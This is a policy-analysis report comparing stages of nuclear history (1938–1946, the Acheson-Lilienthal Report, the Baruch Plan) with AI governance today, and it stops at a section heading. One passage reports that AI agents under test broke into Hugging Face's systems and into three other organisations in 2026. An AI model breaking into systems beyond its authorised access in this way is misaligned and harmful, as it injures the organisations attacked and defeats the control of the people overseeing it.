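# Choosing which historical stage of a technology to compare with AI today

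## What it means to choose a stage, and why it changes the lesson

People who propose rules for artificial intelligence (AI) often look for a precedent in how governments handled an earlier technology. Nuclear technology is among the most popular choices, but its lesson depends on the date they pick. In March 1946 a US government committee backed an international authority with a worldwide monopoly over most atomic work, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history. A reader who stops there will want an international body to own the most powerful AI. A reader who starts after 1968 will find the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which a few states kept their bombs and the others promised to build none, and will want a similar treaty between the countries that have such AI and those that do not.

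Genetic engineering and the internet, two other common precedents, behave the same way: the lesson depends on the year.

Both nuclear readings now have advocates. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (June 2026) told the story of the Baruch Plan, the version of the 1946 proposal that went to the United Nations, so that it first sounded like a pause in AI development. Rufo Guerreschi runs a Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which has a 356-page memo and a list of people around President Trump whom it hopes to win over. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (June 2026) took its template from the Cold War treaties on anti-ballistic missiles, intermediate-range missiles and strategic arms, the oldest from 1972. The two templates can't be combined, because treaties that cap what two rivals hold serve no purpose if one international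 body owns the dangerous technology.

### The three components of a stage

A stage is a dated period in a technology's history. It has three components. The first is the state of the technology, including what works, what it costs, and what people know about its dangers. The second is the actors and their politics, meaning who can build the technology and how they regard one another. The third is the means of control available at the time, such as laws, treaties, inspectors, or a scarce material that a government can count and lock up.

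These components develop at different rates, so a comparison can be true of one and false of another. One example is the claim that AI today is like nuclear weapons in 1946.

The claim holds up fairly well for governance instruments. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, list seven proposals for controlling atomic energy between July 1944 and June 1946. None of them was a working institution, and the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, points out that the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to build. Similarly for AI, Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, counts hundreds of guides, frameworks and principles, and finds the international response overwhelmingly non-binding. He also cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that seven states had joined all seven of the most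 important international initiatives and about a hundred had joined none. Some binding law exists (the European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024), but none has worldwide reach.

In 1946 one government had all the atomic bombs, whereas with AI, as Chesterman describes it, a small number of private companies decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. States still have a great deal of power over those companies, but they do not own the technology.

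It is harder to say which stage the technology itself has reached. By January 1946 humanity had set off three nuclear explosions, one test and two attacks, and people knew what the weapon did to a city. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, written when the AI Act was still a draft, found no "comparably visceral evidence" of AI's destructive power. Later events can overturn that judgement. Even in the nuclear case, Röhrlich thinks it is too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima convinced world leaders to stop the spread of the bomb.

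The comparison with 1946 is roughly right about instruments, wrong about actors and disputable about the technology. The distinction matters because a recommendation does not depend equally on all three. The 1946 proposal required a government that held the entire stock of bombs and could, at least in principle, hand it over. Where several companies build the leading AI systems, nobody holds them all and could hand them over. The institutions are still being designed, as they were in 1946, which is a reason to design some kind of institution, but not specifically an international owner.

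Much of the difference between 1946 and 1968 also came from the actors. By 1968 several states had the bomb, and the United States and the Soviet Union, expecting many more to get it, had entered what Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* calls a "tacit partnership" to limit its spread.

### Matching by maturity and matching by endpoint

Suppose a family brings home an eight-week-old Great Dane and asks a neighbour who has raised one for advice. His advice will be about house-training and chewed slippers if he describes his own dog at eight weeks, but about fences if he describes it at three years, when it weighed nearly as much as he did.

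Maturity matching compares AI with the stage at which a precedent was as developed as AI is now, as in the advice about slippers. Endpoint matching compares AI with the stage at which a precedent had the powers AI is expected to have later, as in the advice about fences. Both labels were coined for this report.

Readers can assume a stage of AI without noticing. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, offers sensible conditions for choosing a historical model. If AI poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and has physical assets that can be monitored, an international structure like the one for nuclear technology may suit it. If it poses minimal risks, a model like that of the internet may do. If it is both accessible and very risky, genetic engineering may be the better guide. But the conditions don't specify which stage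 of AI to assess. One reader may apply them to this year's AI and another to the AI she expects in ten years, and they can arrive at different models. They would be disagreeing about which AI to assess, though it would look like a disagreement about history.

Maturity matching relies on facts that can be checked today, while endpoint matching relies on a forecast. That alone doesn't make maturity matching better, because a forecast can be worth acting on, as it is for the family with the puppy, who would be unwise to ignore the fence.

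### The Collingridge dilemma

The standard argument for why policymakers should care which stage AI is at goes back to David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that early in a technology's life, a society could control it easily but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

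The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains both halves of the dilemma. Knowledge comes late because a young technology is still changing, and many of its effects appear only after firms have sold it widely in products and people have adjusted their behaviour. Control becomes difficult because the same process creates groups with an interest in keeping the technology going. Collingridge called the result entrenchment, meaning that the technology is so widely built into society that changing it is slow and costly. He measured this difficulty by the control cost, which is the cost of applying a remedy to a decision that turns out to be mistaken.

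One of his examples, which Genus and Stirling retell, shows how a technology can become entrenched without anyone being foolish or corrupt. Energy planners who fear a shortage assume generous growth in demand and build more supply. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply by using more energy. The forecast comes true, so expansion again looks like the safe choice, and the alternatives (smaller plants, less waste) never get a proper trial.

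Choosing a stage for AI means choosing a position along this path. On Collingridge's account, saying that AI is at an early stage implies that it is still easy to control and that evidence is still scarce. The natural policy is then to act on incomplete evidence, preferably with measures that can be undone. If AI is instead at a late stage, most of the evidence is in and powerful interests have formed, so policymakers have to bargain with those interests.

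A policymaker who mistakes a late stage for an early one will design a policy that depends on choices no longer available. If she instead mistakes an early stage for a late one, she will treat as fixed what she could still have changed easily, and if she waits long enough, it will become fixed.

Lead time, the time between deciding to create a rule or institution and having it work, makes this problem worse. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took more than a decade to build and opened in 1957, when three states had nuclear weapons. An institution that takes that long to build has to fit both the stage when its founders first want it and the stage when it starts work.

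The dilemma is a tendency with exceptions, though. *Social Control of Technological Risks* separates the conditions for knowledge from the conditions for control and finds that they vary considerably from case to case. Many new technologies do damage through familiar pollutants, so the harm can be understood early. In civil nuclear power, the risk of a rare accident is hard to calculate, yet control is strong because the danger is concentrated in a few plants, competent organisations run them, and there is little political opposition to strict safety as such.

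The article, which predates today's language models, lists AI as a weakly defined technology, along with nanotechnology and synthetic biology. Knowledge of these technologies' risks is poor because the risks depend on so many different uses. Control is also poor because a rule for so loose a category tends to hit the wrong activities or be easy to evade. If that is right, AI may not be as easy to control in its early stage as Collingridge's account suggests. Just Security's article offers a partial answer, which is that regulators could target computing hardware because it is physical and can be inspected.

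*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that Collingridge did not regard his dilemma as insurmountable. His remedies included keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions with low fixed costs, so that a mistake wastes less. These remedies depend less on knowing what stage a technology has reached, but some judgment of the stage is still needed because keeping options open is much easier before the technology is entrenched.

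### Which nuclear stages writers on AI have chosen

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a literature review by Sophia Hatz (2025), a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, provides evidence on which stages people pick. It covers 43 English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, which she found by searching two scholarly databases, a preprint archive and the web, then following up reference lists. Each work had to be mainly about AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain, in which she includes the Cold War rivalry around the bomb. She excluded works that engaged too little with any nuclear case or theory, made no recommendation, or only wanted existing agreements or law to cover a particular use of AI, such as autonomous weapons.

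She sorts them into four problem areas:

- The early development and governance of a transformative technology, where authors study the years from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first attempts at control.
- International security and strategy, where they borrow ideas such as deterrence.
- International institutions and agreements, with the IAEA and the arms control treaties as the usual models.
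- Domestic safety regulation, where the models are nuclear power regulators and the law on liability for accidents.

Endpoint matching appears in the work on strategy. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) adapt mutual assured destruction, the condition in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other, to a future contest over superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has such AI. They compare the contest to a Cold War stand-off because of what they expect AI to become.

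The review's most relevant finding for choosing a stage is that scholars' own choices have changed over time. Early studies often drew on the 1940s, and Hatz cites Katja Grace (2015), Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) and Toby Ord (2022) as examples. More recent work frequently draws on later nuclear stages, with their inspectors, regulators and treaties. Hatz attributes this change to the rapid development of AI itself, and warns that "the most relevant analogy might shift faster than the research cycle". By the time a study is published, a different comparison may fit better than the one it started with.

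Hatz calls the trend an "apparent shift", and the caution is warranted because her evidence for the trend is a set of examples rather than a count by year. Her early examples run to 2022 and her recent ones all date from 2024, so only two years separate the groups. Her own material also includes exceptions. Edward Geist in 2016 and Matthijs Maas in 2019 were already drawing on nuclear arms control. She lists Nicholas Emery-Xu and colleagues with the later-stage works of 2024, but they also revive the 1946 idea of international control. A 2025 RAND study also goes back to the Baruch Plan.

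A rival explanation is that the later authors simply asked different questions. Zaidi and Dafoe wanted to know whether the world could have controlled a dangerous new technology, avoided an arms race and still shared the benefits. Their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), limits the study to the years 1944 to 1951. Anyone asking that question would study those years, however advanced AI was at the time. Law and Ho ask what to learn from an agency that both promotes and controls a technology, which leads to the IAEA and so to 1957 or later. Hatz herself suggests that the new studies of domestic safety may be partly due to the AI Act and the national AI safety institutes, which created demand for practical guidance on risk.

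One way to separate the two explanations is to check whether papers that ask the same question still choose later stages over time. On military AI, they hardly do. Maas in 2019, Hickey in 2024 and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* in 2026 all ask about arms control and all use the arms control treaties, although AI changed enormously over those seven years. Work on international control fits Hatz's explanation better. Zaidi and Dafoe used only the 1940s, while Emery-Xu and colleagues, three years later, added a modified Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both explanations can be true, since progress in AI is one reason people started asking about inspectors and liability. But different questions seem to account for more of the pattern. If so, the move to later stages is weak evidence that the 1940s are no longer a good comparison for AI, and a lesson from 1946 is not out of date just because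 fewer people are writing about it.

Hatz's main conclusion raises a deeper doubt about whether the stage has to fit at all. She argues that the nuclear analogy is useful even where the two technologies differ, because it provides concepts and warnings about what will not work, and makes radical proposals respectable enough to discuss. She seems right about the last use. American officials once proposed an international monopoly, which shows that officials can propose such a thing whatever stage AI has reached. Warnings require a closer match. The RAND study concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Whether that is a warning about AI depends on the actors at a particular stage, specifically whether some country now has a lead that its rivals would fear to see made permanent.

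## Nuclear physics before Hiroshima, 1938 to 1945

The earliest nuclear stage that people compare with AI runs from December 1938, when a German chemist discovered that uranium atoms can split, to August 1945, when the United States destroyed two Japanese cities. For most of that time, a small number of physicists expected an atomic bomb that nobody had yet seen. Researchers who expect AI far more powerful than today's are in a similar position, and Hatz takes this similarity to be the implicit reason for the comparison.

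### From fission to the letter to Roosevelt

The idea of the bomb came before the discovery of nuclear fission. Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist living in London, realised in 1933 that if each atomic reaction set off more than one further reaction, the process would grow exponentially and could power a weapon. He patented this chain reaction and by 1936 had handed the patent to the British military to keep it secret. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), only one other person, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau, had the same idea before 1939. The secret was easy to keep, but there was little to control, because Szilárd did not know which substance would sustain the reaction.

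Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus, and published almost at once, although the Nazi regime worried him. When the news reached Szilárd in January 1939, he decided to ask Enrico Fermi and Frédéric Joliot-Curie to keep quiet, because he thought they were the two physicists most likely to see that fission might make a chain reaction possible. A bad cold delayed him, and within about a week Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer had each thought of the chain reaction independently.

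Fermi gave in to Szilárd after some argument. Joliot-Curie's team in Paris did not, and in April 1939 they published a measurement showing that uranium releases enough neutrons to keep a chain reaction going. A week later the *New York Times* ran an article on the possibility of huge fission explosions, and on the same day Germany held a secret meeting about fission. For roughly three months, a handful of people could have kept the central idea secret if they had all agreed. After April they could keep only details secret, such as which materials a bomb would need and how much of them.

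Szilárd also persuaded Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt, in a letter dated 2 August 1939, that Germany might be working on an atomic bomb, as Physics World's *Leo Szilard* recounts. Roosevelt's officials set up a committee, which achieved very little in three years. In July 1941 a British group, the MAUD committee, reported that about ten kilograms of a rare form of uranium would make a bomb. The head of the American committee filed the report without showing it to his scientists. They learned of it only because Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied.

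### The Manhattan Project and Bohr's appeals

In September 1942 the US government put General Leslie Groves in charge and made the bomb a top priority. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and over the next three years the government spent more than a hundred times what it had spent in the previous three. The government now decided who worked on the bomb and what they could publish. By the end of the war, the US and Britain together also controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore, but that control could not last because low-grade ore is plentiful.

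The government had much less control over knowledge than it believed. John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, gave the Soviet Union a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941, at about the time the American scientists saw it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, later gave the Soviets detailed bomb designs.

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed that the Americans and British tell the Soviets about the bomb before using it and bring them in as partners, to prevent an arms race. Ord credits him with convincing Roosevelt. Winston Churchill refused to make any such concession, but the Soviets already knew the secret, so sharing it would have given away less than he thought. No one knows whether Bohr's plan would have prevented the Cold War.

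By the summer of 1945 the main open question was how to use the weapon. Four leading physicists tried to devise a harmless demonstration that would make Japan surrender, but reluctantly concluded that they could not. The project tested its first bomb on 16 July. The next day Szilárd and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman to tell Japan the full terms and give it a chance to surrender before using the bomb, but the petition never reached him. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August, killing about 70,000 people immediately and about 140,000 in all within five months. It dropped a second bomb on Nagasaki three days later. On 12 August the government itself published much of the science in the Smyth Report.

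### What Szilárd's secrecy campaign achieved

Szilárd is an attractive model for people who worry about AI because he seems to have foreseen a dangerous technology years ahead and acted on it. Katja Grace's 2015 study, commissioned by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examined whether that story is true (MIRI, *New report*, 2015). According to Hatz's summary, she found that his success was at best limited or ambiguous. His efforts probably contributed to later censorship of atomic research and made physicists more aware of what their work could lead to.

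The case of graphite shows why she could not be more definite. Fermi found that graphite works well in a nuclear reactor, and Szilárd talked him out of publishing. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly, so they relied instead on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Szilárd's secrecy may have kept the Germans from correcting their mistake, but they might have overlooked Fermi's paper anyway, since they apparently never noticed an accurate measurement that Soviet physicists published in a prominent American journal in 1940.

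The record on plutonium, the other bomb material, is also mixed. In May 1940 Szilárd persuaded the physicist Louis Turner to delay a paper on how to make it. German scientists had the idea by July anyway, but the Soviets did not have it until their spies reported it in 1943.

Szilárd's warning to Roosevelt had a more troubling effect. He and Einstein presented the danger as a German bomb, and the natural response was for America to build its own. Germany never came close to building one, and Einstein said after the war that if he had known this, he "would have done nothing." Ord still thinks the race was reasonable given what people knew at the time, which seems fair. Even so, anyone who warns a government about AI by pointing to a rival's progress should expect that government to speed up its own AI development.

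### Ord's argument that safety work cannot wait

Ord draws his main lesson for AI from the Soviet spies. He argues that a leading laboratory has to work on safety while it makes AI more powerful, rather than just before the AI reaches strong general intelligence, as some people have suggested. Even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, he says, key ideas would leak between about two months and two years after each breakthrough. Rivals would then be close behind, leaving the laboratory almost no time for safety work it had postponed.

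Ord acknowledges that only the Soviets spied this well, and that they had an unusual supply of recruits who believed in communism and saw themselves as helping a wartime ally. He still suspects that spying will stay effective, and suggests that a belief in open technology could now motivate leakers as communism once did. Commercial laboratories in peacetime would also find it harder than Los Alamos did to keep secrets.

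A larger gap in the argument, however, is that a country with a leaked idea still has to build the bomb. The Soviets had detailed designs by October 1945 but didn't test their first weapon until 1949. They had to find uranium, of which they had only a couple of tonnes in 1943, and then build reactors and plants. The usual estimate is that spying saved them one to two years. So even the most successful atomic espionage of the war left the United States with a four-year lead, which is a good deal of time for safety work.

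Ord's conclusion therefore requires that an AI laboratory's rivals can turn stolen ideas into a working system much faster than the Soviets did. They probably can, because they already have the staff and the computers. Ferguson (2026) counts around five leading American companies, as well as Chinese competitors, in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*. A thief may not even need the ideas, because AI models themselves can be copied and transferred (Digi24, *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*). The argument is sound for AI, but largely because AI differs from the bomb in these ways.

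It also assumes that a laboratory can gain time for safety work only by being ahead. If the leaders all agreed to slow down, they could do that work without a lead. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slower pace in September 2026, and Ferguson (2026), in *AIpocalypse Now*, complained that nearly everyone suddenly agreed with him. But agreeing in principle doesn't yet give laboratories any more time, and a laboratory that postpones safety work is betting that they will actually slow down.

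*Reflections on making the atomic bomb* (2023) argues that pauses are unlikely to help in the long run. It claims that without the Manhattan Project, the bomb would have arrived several years later, probably in several countries at once. That may be right, but the wartime record supports it only weakly. All five major powers tried to build a bomb during the war and only one succeeded, partly because governments hesitated to spend so much on something that might not work.

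Finally, early safety work has to be possible. In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American programme, noticed that the heat of a nuclear explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. His colleagues immediately did the calculations and convinced themselves and him that it would not. This was three years before the first test, but only after they understood roughly what kind of bomb they were building. A physicist who had studied the bomb's safety in 1939 might have studied the wrong kind of bomb, since one estimate published that year put the uranium needed at 44 tons. AI researchers are better placed because they can experiment on existing systems.

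The atmosphere calculation also had a weakness, because wartime secrecy prevented outside review and the people checking it wanted the bomb to work. Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe, drawing on the postwar years, similarly argue that secrecy can badly damage both deliberation inside an organisation and trust between rivals.

### The argument that AI has had no Hiroshima

People often place AI at this stage because nothing like Hiroshima has happened with AI yet. Hiroshima was a demonstration event, meaning an event that shows a technology's harm beyond dispute. A *Foreign Affairs* essay of September 2026, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval published in Russian translation, says that AI has not had the moment when fear turns into political action, and that waiting for one would be too dangerous.

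The obvious candidates are the incidents of 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). After the attack, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). The *Foreign Affairs* essay mentions similar disclosures by Google and Meta.

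The essay reports alarm in Washington, and a US senator opened an investigation of OpenAI (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, September 2026). But the essay describes the incidents as ambiguous. They caused no large-scale damage and are remote from most people's lives, so according to the essay they are unlikely to sustain the political pressure that lasting oversight needs.

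That judgement seems right. The incidents proved that AI agents under test can break into real organisations, but people still disagree about how much harm such agents could do, and the incidents don't settle that. The better nuclear comparison is the Paris measurement of April 1939. Specialists learned from it that a chain reaction was possible, but everyone else could still doubt that a bomb would follow. The comparison is imperfect because the 2026 incidents had victims and the Paris experiment did not.

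Hiroshima revealed the bomb's existence and its harm on the same day. Companies already sell powerful AI systems to the public, while the worst harms remain a forecast. A technology can also spread through the whole economy without ever having a demonstration event. The lack of an event like Hiroshima therefore shows that AI's worst harms have not been publicly proven, but it is little evidence of how advanced or entrenched AI is. It doesn't establish that AI as a whole is at the stage of 1939 or 1944.

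An AI Hiroshima may also not bring the cooperation people hope for. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* recalls that, within days of the attack, the magazine's editor, Freda Kirchwey, called for a world authority over the bomb. But Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty took a quarter of a century to come into force. He fears that even a disaster on that scale would not bring countries and companies together over AI, because they compete too fiercely, the United States and China lack an obvious logic of mutual destruction, and the harm would fall unevenly.

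The last of these reasons is weak, because Hiroshima's harm also fell on one country. Competition between companies is a more serious obstacle, which the governments of 1945 did not face. Garton Ash could have added that the bombing made control harder by proving to the Soviet government that a bomb was feasible. The Soviets expanded their programme immediately.

### What this stage recommends for AI

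These years support acting before there is proof of harm. Safety research can start as soon as researchers know roughly what they are building, and outsiders should check that research. Security is worthwhile even if it only delays rivals, as long as nobody plans as though the secrets were safe. Early warning is worth giving, but Einstein's letter and the MAUD report both went to a committee that did little with them. A government needs people who can understand a warning and have the authority to act on it.

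Nuclear physics in this period least resembles AI in secrecy and state control. The most valuable secret of the early 1940s was that a bomb could be built at all. AI companies have no equivalent, because they advertise what their systems can do. They can still protect details, such as training methods and the models themselves. Groves could enforce secrecy within a government-run project. In June 2026, by contrast, President Trump signed an order asking some AI companies to let the government review powerful new models 30 days before release, as The Free Press noted in its introduction to Ferguson's article. A government that wants tighter security at these companies has to persuade them or pass a law.

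## Nuclear weapons in 1946 and the plan for international ownership

Hiroshima had shown that an atomic bomb worked, and governments began to consider who should own the means of making one. At the start of 1946 only the United States had the bomb, though Britain and Canada shared some of its knowledge and raw materials. No treaty limited the weapon, but the United Nations, then a few months old, had just set up an Atomic Energy Commission to study how to control it. No power station ran on nuclear energy and uranium had few commercial uses, so a strict rule would have hurt almost no industry.

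### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out an American position. The committee gave the job to five consultants: David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority (a public power agency), the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and three executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies. After about seven weeks, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) presented *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, which became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

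The consultants unanimously concluded that the first plan they considered, in which countries would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check, would fail. Most of the steps in making fuel for a power station are the same as those in making explosive for a bomb. An inspector would therefore learn little from finding a reactor, because he would still have to find out what its owner would do with the plutonium.

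Inspectors would also fall behind, because the technology was changing fast and they could not search effectively for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. The consultants thought that only an agency doing its own research could keep up, and doubted that good scientists would join one that only audited other people. They cited an estimate that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check the staff as well as the meters. Foreign officials questioning a country's scientists would cause constant offence, and any government that suspected its rivals of cheating would have a reason to cheat too.

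They proposed changing what counted as a violation. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would control the world's uranium and thorium. It alone would mine them, enrich uranium, run the reactors that make plutonium and study atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do everything else, including medical research and running some kinds of power station, though some of this work would need a licence. A government would break the rules by opening its own uranium mine, whatever it said the uranium was for. The Authority would still need inspectors, but they would be looking for mines and plants, which is much easier than working out what a government intends.

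This plan depended on the fact that uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction. Geologists also believed that rich deposits occurred only in special conditions. Barnard and colleagues acknowledged that control would be far harder if atomic energy could be extracted from clay or iron.

The plan also allowed for the Authority's collapse. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, its rivals would still have similar plants on theirs. The Authority's guards could not hold off an army, but everyone would know what the seizure meant, and it would leave no country defenceless.

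A technical weakness of the plan was that some of the power stations left to countries would run on denatured fuel, which is mixed with another form of the same element so that it would work in a reactor but not in a bomb. The consultants admitted that a country with enough skill could reverse the process. Other scientists soon attacked the idea, and Zaidi and Dafoe report that this kind of denaturing turned out to be impossible.

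The consultants also did not say when the United States would stop making bombs. Under their plan, the Authority would take over raw materials first and bombs last. They regarded the order of most of the steps as negotiable, and thought it would affect whether other countries accepted the plan but not whether the plan would work. Acheson's committee estimated that disclosing the facts needed to discuss the plan could save a well-equipped country up to a year of a five-year bomb programme.

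### Baruch, Gromyko and the question of who goes first

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan to the United Nations, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and changed their plan before he presented it on 14 June 1946.

Baruch added punishment for violations, which could include atomic attack. Under the United Nations Charter, the five great powers all had to agree before the Security Council could punish anyone, so the Soviet Union could have vetoed its own punishment. Baruch insisted that there be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", in a speech quoted in the Australian diplomatic cable *312 Evatt to Chifley and Makin*. He also returned uranium mining and refining to private industry and made a survey of Soviet resources the plan's first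 step.

The veto clause got most of the attention, though it was probably the least important issue. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the clause "unrealistic". Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, thought it was meaningless because, if a country broke the treaty, the others could take any action they thought necessary, including war, with or without a veto. But Baruch had told Americans that the clause was essential, which made it hard for him to give up.

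The survey mattered more. Wallace compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, the secrecy of its research progress and of its uranium supply. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to reveal both at the start, while the United States kept its bombs and could still walk away. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Inspections could also have revealed targets for American bombers.

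On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. The United States would have given up its bombs before anyone had a reliable way to check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Historians believe the Soviet government expected a refusal and made the offer largely as propaganda.

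Each government proposed that the other go first. Better drafting would not have solved this, because the Americans wanted enough access to rule out a secret Soviet programme. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a system that allowed this access without appearing to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

Neither side changed its position in the next six months, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. On 30 December the commission adopted the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (*New York Herald Tribune*, reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*). The plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union did have a veto, and by early 1947 it had failed. By mid-1947 even Oppenheimer, who had drafted much of the original report, wanted the United States to withdraw from the talks. The Soviet Union tested its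 first bomb in August 1949.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Congress settled the question of domestic ownership much faster. The first bill came in October 1945, and Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946. The Act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, made the federal government the owner of the country's fissile material (the material that can fuel a bomb), and restricted what Americans could share with other countries. The United States also proposed international ownership that summer, but it never came into being.

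The domestic fight also damaged the international plan. It was mainly about whether soldiers or civilians should be in charge, and conservatives who sided with the military on that question tended to side with it against international control as well. Scientists were the plan's best advocates, but in 1946 they spent far more effort on the domestic law than on studying the American proposals for international control.

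### Zaidi and Dafoe's lessons, and their limits

Zaidi and Dafoe find it striking how far the idea of international control got. The bomb had frightened people, the war had discredited ordinary politics, new international institutions were being founded, and the scientists had enormous prestige. But support was shallow. Baruch was at best weakly committed, and Truman lost interest once he decided that concessions would not restrain the Soviet Union. Public support was also weak. In September 1945, about 70% of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought the country could not keep it for long.

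Secrecy worsened the government's judgment. A military plan from January 1946 assumed 196 bombs, though the United States had only a handful then and still only about seven at the end of the year. General Groves could win arguments by pointing out that his opponents had not seen the secret evidence. He also used the secrecy rules to silence scientists who correctly thought the Soviet Union would catch up sooner than he expected.

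Policy was muddled in other ways. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, first wanted the Soviet Union to liberalise in return for atomic information, then dropped the condition within a year. Vannevar Bush, who had directed wartime research, complained in November 1945 that he had never taken part in anything "so completely unorganized or so irregular".

Zaidi and Dafoe do not think a more open and orderly government would have succeeded. They think the failure had several causes, more than were needed to produce it, and that only very different circumstances could have prevented it, such as a Soviet Union content with second place or two rivals of equal strength. Their lessons about secrecy and muddle explain why American policy was poor, but not why the plan failed. An AI policymaker who makes the process more open and orderly can expect better proposals, but not a much greater chance of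 agreement.

They also warn that this is a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the result, so they advise readers to rely less on the outcome than on how people formed beliefs and reacted to events along the way. Their evidence is mostly American, because historians know much less about Soviet decisions. The caution about relying on a single case also applies to their own claim that the plan was almost bound to fail, since nobody can test whether it would have succeeded under a different Soviet leader.

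### Too early, or the last chance

There are two common ways to read the failure.

On one reading, the plan came too early. Only the United States had the bomb, so the rivals had nothing equal to exchange. Many American officials expected to stay ahead for years and were not very worried about a race, while Stalin wanted his own bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other. If this is right, a country that leads in AI should not expect its rivals to accept a grand bargain yet, and diplomats should prepare verification methods while they wait for the rivals to become closer to equal.

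On the other reading, 1946 was the last chance for international ownership. There were few bombs, all in one country, and almost no industry to take over. Barnard and colleagues wanted a plan in place before the arms race gained "such momentum that it cannot be stopped". By 1959 there were more than 10,000 nuclear weapons. If this reading is right, governments should negotiate over AI now, while there is less to hand over, and the leader should offer generous terms because its lead will shrink.

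Writers in 2026 draw on both. Rufo Guerreschi's campaign for a Baruch Plan for AI makes most sense if the opportunity is about to disappear. The Nation recalls that by October 1945 its own editors considered world government unfeasible, because people feared a possible enemy more than the distant prospect of atomic destruction. The magazine sees the same fear among today's AI companies and governments, which say they cannot slow down while others press ahead. Its argument suggests that the rivals of 1945 had no shared interest strong enough to act on, which counts against the idea that an opportunity was lost.

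If Stalin would have traded his bomb programme for better terms, such as an early halt to American production, then 1946 was a real chance for agreement. Soviet records could help to settle whether he would have, but the evidence so far suggests not. Documents collected in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. Forty years later the Soviet diplomat Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Such a late recollection is not conclusive, but it fits Stalin's full commitment to the bomb after August 1945.

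International ownership did not become easier once both sides had the bomb, which suggests that the plan didn't fail merely because it came too early. The rivals eventually agreed on a treaty, but it let them keep their arsenals.

So the first reading better explains why the talks failed, but that does not make waiting good advice. International ownership required a stock of weapons and plants small enough to hand over, and rivals who both wanted a deal. The stock was growing too large before both rivals wanted a deal, and the two conditions may never have held in the same year. Waiting may be reasonable for someone who wants a limited treaty on AI, but it is likely to rule out an international owner.

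With AI, which advice to follow depends on whether the leading country offers more equal terms as its rivals catch up, and on whether AI development becomes harder to monitor, for instance because it needs less specialised hardware. Waiting makes sense only if the terms become more equal faster than monitoring becomes harder.

### How well AI matches the conditions of 1946

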